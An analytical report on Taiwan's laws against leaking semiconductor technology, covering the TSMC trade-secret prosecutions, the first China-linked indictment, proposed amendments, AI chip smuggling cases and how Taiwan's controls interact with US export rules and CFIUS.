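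Supporters in the governing party stressed what Taiwan would gain abroad. Chao Tien-lin, a legislator from the party, expected other countries to see Taiwan as a "model student" among trustworthy suppliers, according to Taipei Times. He may be right, but this does not address Yang's point about research funding.

Yang also doubted that the rules would deter the most senior people. Liang Mong-song, a former research director at TSMC, began lecturing at a South Korean university in 2010 and joined Samsung, the university's partner, in 2011. A foreign employer can also pay enough for a recruit to emigrate with their family, and someone who never intends to return has less to fear from a Taiwanese court.

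### Tokyo Electron and Intel

The first major case under the new provisions concerned Tokyo Electron, a Japanese company that sells chipmaking equipment to TSMC. Chen Li-ming, a TSMC engineer, left to join its marketing department. According to the indictment, which Taipei Times reported, Chen repeatedly asked two TSMC engineers, Wu Ping-chun and Ko Yi-ping, for trade secrets between mid-2023 and the first half of 2025. The secrets included details of the equipment that etches circuit patterns into wafers for TSMC's 2-nanometre process. Prosecutors said Tokyo Electron used the material to evaluate and improve its own machines, and that Chen wanted to help it win more of TSMC's orders.

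TSMC found irregularities during an internal investigation and reported them to the authorities on 8 July 2025. In August prosecutors charged the three with offences including extraterritorial use, and sought prison terms of 14, nine and seven years, Taipei Times reported. Prosecutors probably chose extraterritorial use over economic espionage because a private Japanese company is not an arm of the Japanese state. The court later found that Chen had acted "in pursuit of his personal job performance", according to ARY News' *Taiwan jails ex-TSMC engineer in trade secrets case*.

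Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC engineer gets 10-year sentence in tech leak case* (2026) reported that the court sentenced Chen to ten years on 27 April 2026. TVBS explained that the court counted five offences, four for arranging for others to photograph confidential files and one for receiving files from another TSMC engineer, Chen Wei-chieh. Chen Wei-chieh got six years, Wu three and Ko two. The sentences varied with how far the defendants had cooperated, when they had confessed and whether TSMC had forgiven them. Ko's sentence is below even the three-year minimum for extraterritorial use. Lu Yi-yin, an employee of Tokyo Electron's Taiwan unit, received a suspended ten-month sentence and had to pay NT$1 million to the treasury.

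ARY News reported that the unit itself had to pay TSMC NT$100 million and a further fine of NT$50 million because it had failed to supervise its employees properly. Taipei Times reported that the unit was the first company indicted under the National Security Act over leaked technology of this kind, and that the secrets came from the 14-nanometre process as well as the 2-nanometre one.

On 30 July, the Supreme Court rejected appeals by Chen Li-ming and Chen Wei-chieh (Focus Taiwan's *Ex-TSMC employees receive final sentences in trade secret leak case*). Wu and Ko had not appealed (吳, 2026, *快訊／台積電4內鬼最終局！主謀陳力銘判囚10年...陳韋傑關6年*). The outcome is severe for a leak to a supplier that wanted to sell TSMC more machines. It suggests that the courts will protect a listed process even when the information goes to a business partner in a friendly country.

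Lo Wei-jen, a former senior vice president of TSMC, allegedly took data on processes beyond 2 nanometres before joining Intel, an American company. In March 2026, Chuang reported in *Taiwan plans national security law revisions after TSMC data breach* that TSMC had sued and that a court had ordered the seizure of some of Lo's assets. Chuang wrote that Lo faced charges including economic espionage, but also that the investigation was continuing, so prosecutors had probably not yet indicted him. Intel said in November 2025 that it had no reason to believe the allegations had merit.

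### The first case with an alleged China link

On 20 July 2026, prosecutors announced what they described as Taiwan's first indictment over an intended leak of listed technology secrets to China (謝, 2026, *台積電副理涉關鍵技術意圖外流中國 起訴求刑7年*). *Taiwan indicts ex-TSMC employees in first China-linked national core tech espionage case* (Chen, 2026) reported that they had charged four former TSMC employees, but the prosecutors' own statement mentions one, a former deputy manager, for whom they requested seven years in prison. The number four may come from the Tokyo Electron case, in which the court convicted four engineers, or from the four people investigators questioned in the China case.

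*Ex-TSMC manager indicted over alleged bid to leak secrets to China* (Hsieh and Kao, 2026) reports that prosecutors came across the deputy manager while investigating Ding Xiaohu, a Hong Kong national who was allegedly recruiting agents in Taiwan for a Chinese military body. Between May 2023 and February 2024, the two allegedly planned to set up a company in China to analyse chip materials, and the deputy manager drafted a plan to staff it with Taiwanese engineers. To impress investors and advisers, the manager allegedly copied 21 TSMC documents without permission and took them home. TSMC discovered the copying in an internal investigation and recovered all the copies before any technology reached China. Ding has since died.

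The outcome of the trial is therefore likely to depend on what the defendant meant to do with the documents. The date of the copying could also matter, because the new offences did not exist for most of the time the two were allegedly making plans. Anything copied before December 2023 would presumably fall under the Trade Secrets Act, which prosecutors also cited in the indictment. On 22 July the court ordered the defendant held for three months without outside contact, Newtalk reported.

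One indictment is a small number compared with the 67 investigations of China-linked trade secret theft that the Investigation Bureau closed over six years. But some of those investigations must predate the list, and others may have involved technologies not on it.

### Changes proposed in 2026

In early 2026 the Ministry of Justice proposed further amendments to the National Security Act. Its draft would add provisions on taking part in criminal organisations, clarify the liability of intermediaries, and raise penalties for crimes committed for China or other hostile forces. It would also change how prosecutors prove an "intent to harm national security or social stability". The cabinet's version would replace this test of intent with an objective test based on how much danger the conduct created.

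Chuang presents the proposals as a response to the Lo case, but the change to the intent test would probably make little difference to that case. The intent requirement is in Article 7, which punishes people who build organisations for an outside power, and not in Article 8, which punishes the theft of listed technology secrets. The new test would matter more for a network like the one Ding allegedly ran, and the rules on intermediaries could apply to a go-between like the one who allegedly introduced Ding to the TSMC manager.

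The proposals had not become law by late March, when the Legislative Yuan was due to hold a second public hearing on them. The Judicial Yuan, which administers the courts, was consulting experts on what judges should consider when sentencing people for economic espionage and extraterritorial use.

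## Why Taiwan's controls matter to US technology security

The United States has tried since 2019 to keep advanced chips, and the means of making them, away from Chinese companies. That year it put Huawei on its Entity List, so exporters need a licence to send the company controlled US technology. In 2020, it also blocked Huawei from getting chips made anywhere with US technology or software, and TSMC stopped taking Huawei's orders (Fortune, 2024). In October 2022, it imposed controls on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Those controls also require US citizens, permanent residents and companies to get a licence to help advanced chip plants in China, even if they supply nothing American.

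Most Taiwanese engineers have no American passport or green card, so they are not "US persons" in this sense and can work for a Shanghai chipmaker without breaking that rule. Yet much of the relevant experience is in Taiwan. *Chapter 11 Taiwan* (2025), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, reports that in 2022 Taiwan had 69% of the world's capacity for chips below 10 nanometres and South Korea had the other 31%. The United States therefore depends on Taiwanese law to protect know-how that US rules do not cover, but that law also leaves most engineers free to take jobs in China.

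Taiwan's National Security Bureau believes that China is recruiting in Taiwan partly because of foreign technology controls. In an April 2026 report to lawmakers, the bureau said China was poaching talent, stealing technology and buying controlled goods to break through "international technological containment" (Reuters, in Insurance Journal, *China Targets Taiwan's Chip Tech to Evade Global 'Containment'*, 2026). It said China was also trying to get Taiwanese AI and chip companies to set up or keep operations in China. According to Taipei Times, the bureau said front companies were illicitly acquiring advanced chips as well as know-how. These are warnings from an intelligence agency, and they don't establish how much China has gained.

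### The Sophgo chips

In the autumn of 2024, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC says it has not supplied Huawei since September 2020. Claims Journal's *TSMC Could Face $1B or More Fine From US Probe, Sources Say* (2025), a Reuters report, said the US Commerce Department was investigating TSMC's work for Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer affiliated with Bitmain.

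TechInsights found a TSMC-made chip in a Huawei processor, and TSMC then suspended shipments to Sophgo. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping to China chips made at 7 nanometres or below that could be used for AI, and in January 2025 it put Sophgo on the Entity List. Sophgo's link to Huawei is less certain, because the claim that its chip matched the one in Huawei's processor comes from unnamed sources. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, estimated that TSMC had made nearly three million chips of the matching design and that they had likely ended up with Huawei.

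Sophgo denied any business relationship with Huawei and said it had given TSMC evidence of this. heise online's *TSMC faces billion-dollar US fine for alleged chip deliveries to Huawei* reports that Huawei denied bringing the 910B to market, which is hard to reconcile with the fact that TechInsights took one apart.

Chiang Min-yen, whose research SecDev summarises, argues that Bitmain's alleged front companies in Taiwan helped Sophgo keep its access to advanced chips. *Safeguarding the Global Chip Supply* (Simov and Swanström, 2025) describes one arrangement, in which Beijing Jingshi, a Bitmain spin-off, bought design services from WiseCore in Taiwan. WiseCore's Taiwanese engineers completed the designs, ordered the chips from TSMC, and had them packaged and shipped to China. The authorities shut the operation down in 2022. Neither account shows that WiseCore worked on the chip in Huawei's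 processor, so any direct role is an inference.

Screening investors would not have stopped the Sophgo orders, because Sophgo was a customer. Action against hidden employers closed WiseCore, but TSMC kept supplying Sophgo for about two more years. Simov and Swanström point out that WiseCore's business would have been legal if it had only filled orders for a Chinese company with no operations in Taiwan. An earlier raid might have slowed the design work, if engineers in Taiwan did any of it.

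US export controls were the more relevant safeguard in this case. They apply to TSMC's factories in Taiwan because the equipment there includes US technology. They bar TSMC from making chips for Huawei, and from making certain advanced chips for any customer in China without a licence. Heim said that TSMC should not have made a chip of this design for a company headquartered in China.

TSMC should have asked questions about this chip, because it had tens of billions of transistors and came from a little-known affiliate of a company that designs bitcoin mining hardware. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC faces $1 billion US fine for making chips for blacklisted Huawei* partly defends TSMC on the grounds that a manufacturer cannot tell from a design who created it or who will use it.

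The US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions, and Reuters' sources said the fine could exceed US$1 billion. The US government had taken no public action against TSMC by April 2025. In January 2025 it had issued a rule requiring manufacturers to presume that an advanced chip is a restricted AI chip unless an approved company vouches for it. In August 2026 a member of the House of Representatives was still asking the government to enforce Biden-era rules on customer checks, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*.

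### How CFIUS differs from Taiwan's permits

Taiwan borrowed part of its 2020 ownership test from the law on the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS). CFIUS reviews particular transactions by investors from almost any country, and most of those investors can choose whether to file. Taiwan, by contrast, requires every mainland Chinese investor to get permission before investing.

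| | CFIUS | Taiwan's rules on mainland companies |
|---|---|---|
| Who must file | Investors in some deals involving critical technology or a large foreign government stake; filing is otherwise voluntary | All mainland investors, including third-area companies they own or control |
| What triggers review | Control of a US business, some smaller stakes in sensitive businesses, some property deals | Investing in a Taiwanese business, opening a branch or doing business |
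| Opening a new office | Generally outside its powers | Needs a permit |
| Hiring engineers | Not covered in itself | Illegal if the employer is operating without a permit |
| Failing to file | Fine of up to US$5 million or the value of the deal, whichever is greater; possible forced sale | Investment: fine of up to NT$25 million and possible forced sale. Operation: up to three years in prison and a fine of up to NT$15 million |

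For a large acquisition, the American penalty is much heavier than Taiwan's, which has a fixed ceiling. An investor that fails to make a required CFIUS filing could be fined the full purchase price.

Taiwan's rules on hiring by Chinese companies are stricter than those of the United States. A Chinese design company can generally open an office in California and recruit under its own name, although export controls limit what technology its staff may send to China. It has little reason to pose as a Samoan company. This may be why Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US Defense Department official who tracked Chinese economic espionage, called the front-company method "more specific to Taiwan, at least as far as semiconductors go", as Edwards reports.

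US export controls have become more like Taiwan's rules on third-area companies. On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department confirmed that sellers need a licence to supply advanced AI chips to any company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in China, wherever the company itself is located. Tech Times' *BIS Closed China AI Chip Loophole* (2026) reports that Chinese firms may have been able to buy such chips without a licence for 18 months, though Trump administration officials disputed that any gap had existed. Taiwan's test is broader in one way, because a large enough Chinese stake counts even if the company and its parent are headquartered elsewhere.

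### Taiwan's export controls

Taiwan has its own export permit system for what it calls strategic high-tech commodities, which include military goods and items with both civilian and military uses. Nenni explains in *Taiwan blends semiconductor innovation and regulation to stay ahead* that sales to organisations on the government's export-control list can count as high-risk and face further review. Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC to this list in June 2025. The United States had added Huawei to its Entity List in 2019 and SMIC in December 2020.

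The controls on goods are narrower. On 1 July 2026 Chung Chia-pin, a legislator from the governing party, complained that they covered only 12 categories of chipmaking equipment for China, while more than 10,000 items were listed for other restricted destinations. The Central News Agency reported that economy minister Kung Ming-hsin promised to review the 12 categories and add to them if necessary, but said changing the law would involve other ministries. The US-Taiwan trade agreement of early 2026, which paired lower US tariffs with Taiwanese investment in American chipmaking, had evidently not closed this gap by then.

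Taiwan now helps to enforce American restrictions. In May 2026 prosecutors said they were investigating shipments of AI servers with advanced Nvidia chips to China, Hong Kong and Macau, and raids on technology companies followed in June, according to AFP's *Taiwan raids tech firms in China AI chip smuggling probe* (2026). Associated Press' *Taiwan charges 9 over illegal AI server exports to China* (2026) reported that prosecutors in Keelung charged nine people on 24 August, including a manager at Nvidia and two people from the server maker Super Micro, though Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) counts eight. Prosecutors asked for the maximum of five years in prison for four of those charged.

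Some of the defendants allegedly set up a company in Japan, and some created fake websites and falsified information to get around the restrictions. Prosecutors said 74 servers reached China:

- 50 through Indonesia
- 16 directly
- 8 through Japan and then Hong Kong

Another 56 servers never left Taiwan. The authorities therefore stopped 43% of the servers they know about, a figure that excludes any shipments they never discovered. About 590 processors reached China, assuming the usual eight per server. That is far fewer than the nearly three million Sophgo chips Heim estimates, although each of the processors in these servers is far more powerful than a Sophgo chip.

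In the October case, prosecutors in New Taipei charged ten people with reselling restricted Texas Instruments and Analog Devices chips to Hong Kong for use in Chinese missiles and military radar. The chips are used in radar receivers, electronic reconnaissance and jamming. According to *涉冒名中科院進口軍用晶片轉賣中港 10人獲利逾3億遭起訴* (曹, 2026), the alleged organiser had worked in sales for a chip distributor and knew that both manufacturers accepted Taiwan's main military research institute as a customer. From 2017 the group allegedly named the institute as the end user on purchase documents and forged its seals. It also allegedly relabelled products from the Philippines, South Korea and Singapore as made in Taiwan to get them past Taiwanese customs. The group allegedly made a profit of more than NT$300 million (about US$9 million), and prosecutors sought a ten-year prison sentence for the alleged organiser.

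The charges were fraud, forgery and money laundering rather than export-control offences, likely in part because Taiwan's export-control list for China is narrow. If so, prosecutors can punish smugglers who lie to get American chips, but might struggle to punish a reseller who didn't lie. Prosecutors also said the scheme could lead the United States to wrongly believe that Taiwan was deliberately helping China obtain military chips. Taiwan evidently has both diplomatic and military reasons to bring such cases.

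### Keeping TSMC's newest process at home

The two governments' interests diverge over where TSMC makes its best chips. Washington wants advanced production in the United States, and TSMC has committed US$165 billion to plants, packaging facilities and a research centre in Arizona. USCC cites a Boston Consulting Group projection that the United States will have 28% of leading-edge capacity by 2032, while the combined share of Taiwan and South Korea falls to 56%.

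In 2025 Taiwan's legislature amended Article 22 of the Industrial Innovation Act to require advance approval for certain investments abroad. Officials can refuse or revoke approval if an investment threatens national security or harms economic development. Premier Cho Jung-tai confirmed that the government would use the article to apply an "N minus 1" rule. The rule limits TSMC's foreign plants, including those in the United States, to technology at least one generation behind its newest in Taiwan.

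The amendment has probably changed little so far. According to heise online's *Now official*, TSMC already develops each process in Taiwan and starts production there, then moves it to America years later, because that costs less. When the amendment passed, TSMC was making 3-nanometre chips in Taiwan and an improved 5-nanometre generation in Arizona. The rule would start to matter if Washington pressed TSMC to start production with a new process in both places at once. Even then, TechSpot notes, it is unclear which process would count as the newest when TSMC has two flagship versions for different kinds of chip.

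The fines are small for a company of TSMC's size. Investing without approval carries a fine of NT$50,000 to NT$1 million. TechSpot reports a maximum of NT$10 million (about US$308,000) for repeated or serious violations, while Nenni puts repeat fines at no more than NT$1 million. The power to block or revoke an investment is a stronger deterrent.

The approval system was not yet in force in spring 2026 because the Ministry of Economic Affairs had not issued the implementing rules, and there is no sign that it has issued them since. TechSpot had expected the rules to take effect around the end of 2025.

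The Lo Wei-jen case has produced a similar conflict of interests. Resilience Media notes that the US government took a 10% stake in Intel in 2025, so by pursuing a former TSMC executive who joined Intel, Taiwan may be acting against a company that Washington partly owns. A judge in the national security division of the Taipei District Court told the outlet that the case had made no progress.

### Closer coordination, and how much it could achieve

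Eftimiades wants Washington to coordinate policy with Taiwan on hidden Chinese employers. He said the United States had its "hands full" with theft inside its own borders, and that "we lose trillions of dollars in wealth", though that figure is not an estimate of losses through Taiwan. The Sophgo case gives his proposal some support. Taiwan's allegations against Bitmain had been public since 2021, yet TSMC was still supplying Sophgo, a Bitmain affiliate, in 2024. If a Taiwanese investigation had automatically triggered a check of the suspect's affiliates under US export rules, someone might have looked at Sophgo's orders sooner.

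A permit system for employers in Taiwan would probably not slow China much. It does not cover moves like that of Liang Mong-song, the former TSMC research director who went to Samsung and then joined SMIC in 2017. By 2023, SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Huawei. Hui He also thinks poaching has slowed partly because China now trains more of its own engineers. If so, Taiwan's rules matter less each year.

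Taiwan's controls also leave a gap around suppliers. Simov and Swanström describe how L&K Engineering, a Taiwanese company that builds cleanrooms for chip factories, expanded legally into China and became a key supplier to SMIC. Taiwan did not treat cleanrooms as a core technology.

China can also look for talent without opening an office. *China's other semiconductor "spy" story* (Feng and Tatlow, 2026) describes leaked documents from Jinan University in Guangzhou. Researchers there used LinkedIn, patents and social media to screen more than 12,000 chip professionals worldwide, and picked out about 440 ethnic Chinese and then 11 "leading talents". The documents profile two senior employees of a Taiwanese company and recommend approaching such people through alumni and professional associations. They do not show that anyone accepted an offer, and the people named may not have known they were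 targets.

Experts cited by Edwards estimate that China is three to ten years behind TSMC at the leading edge. Much of that gap is hard to attribute to Taiwan's controls, because since 2019 China has also been unable to buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuit patterns on wafers. But the equipment limits may make experienced engineers more valuable. SMIC made its 7-nanometre chips on older machines, which takes extra steps and considerable skill to keep defects low. Taiwan's controls probably help most by making engineers with that skill harder to hire.
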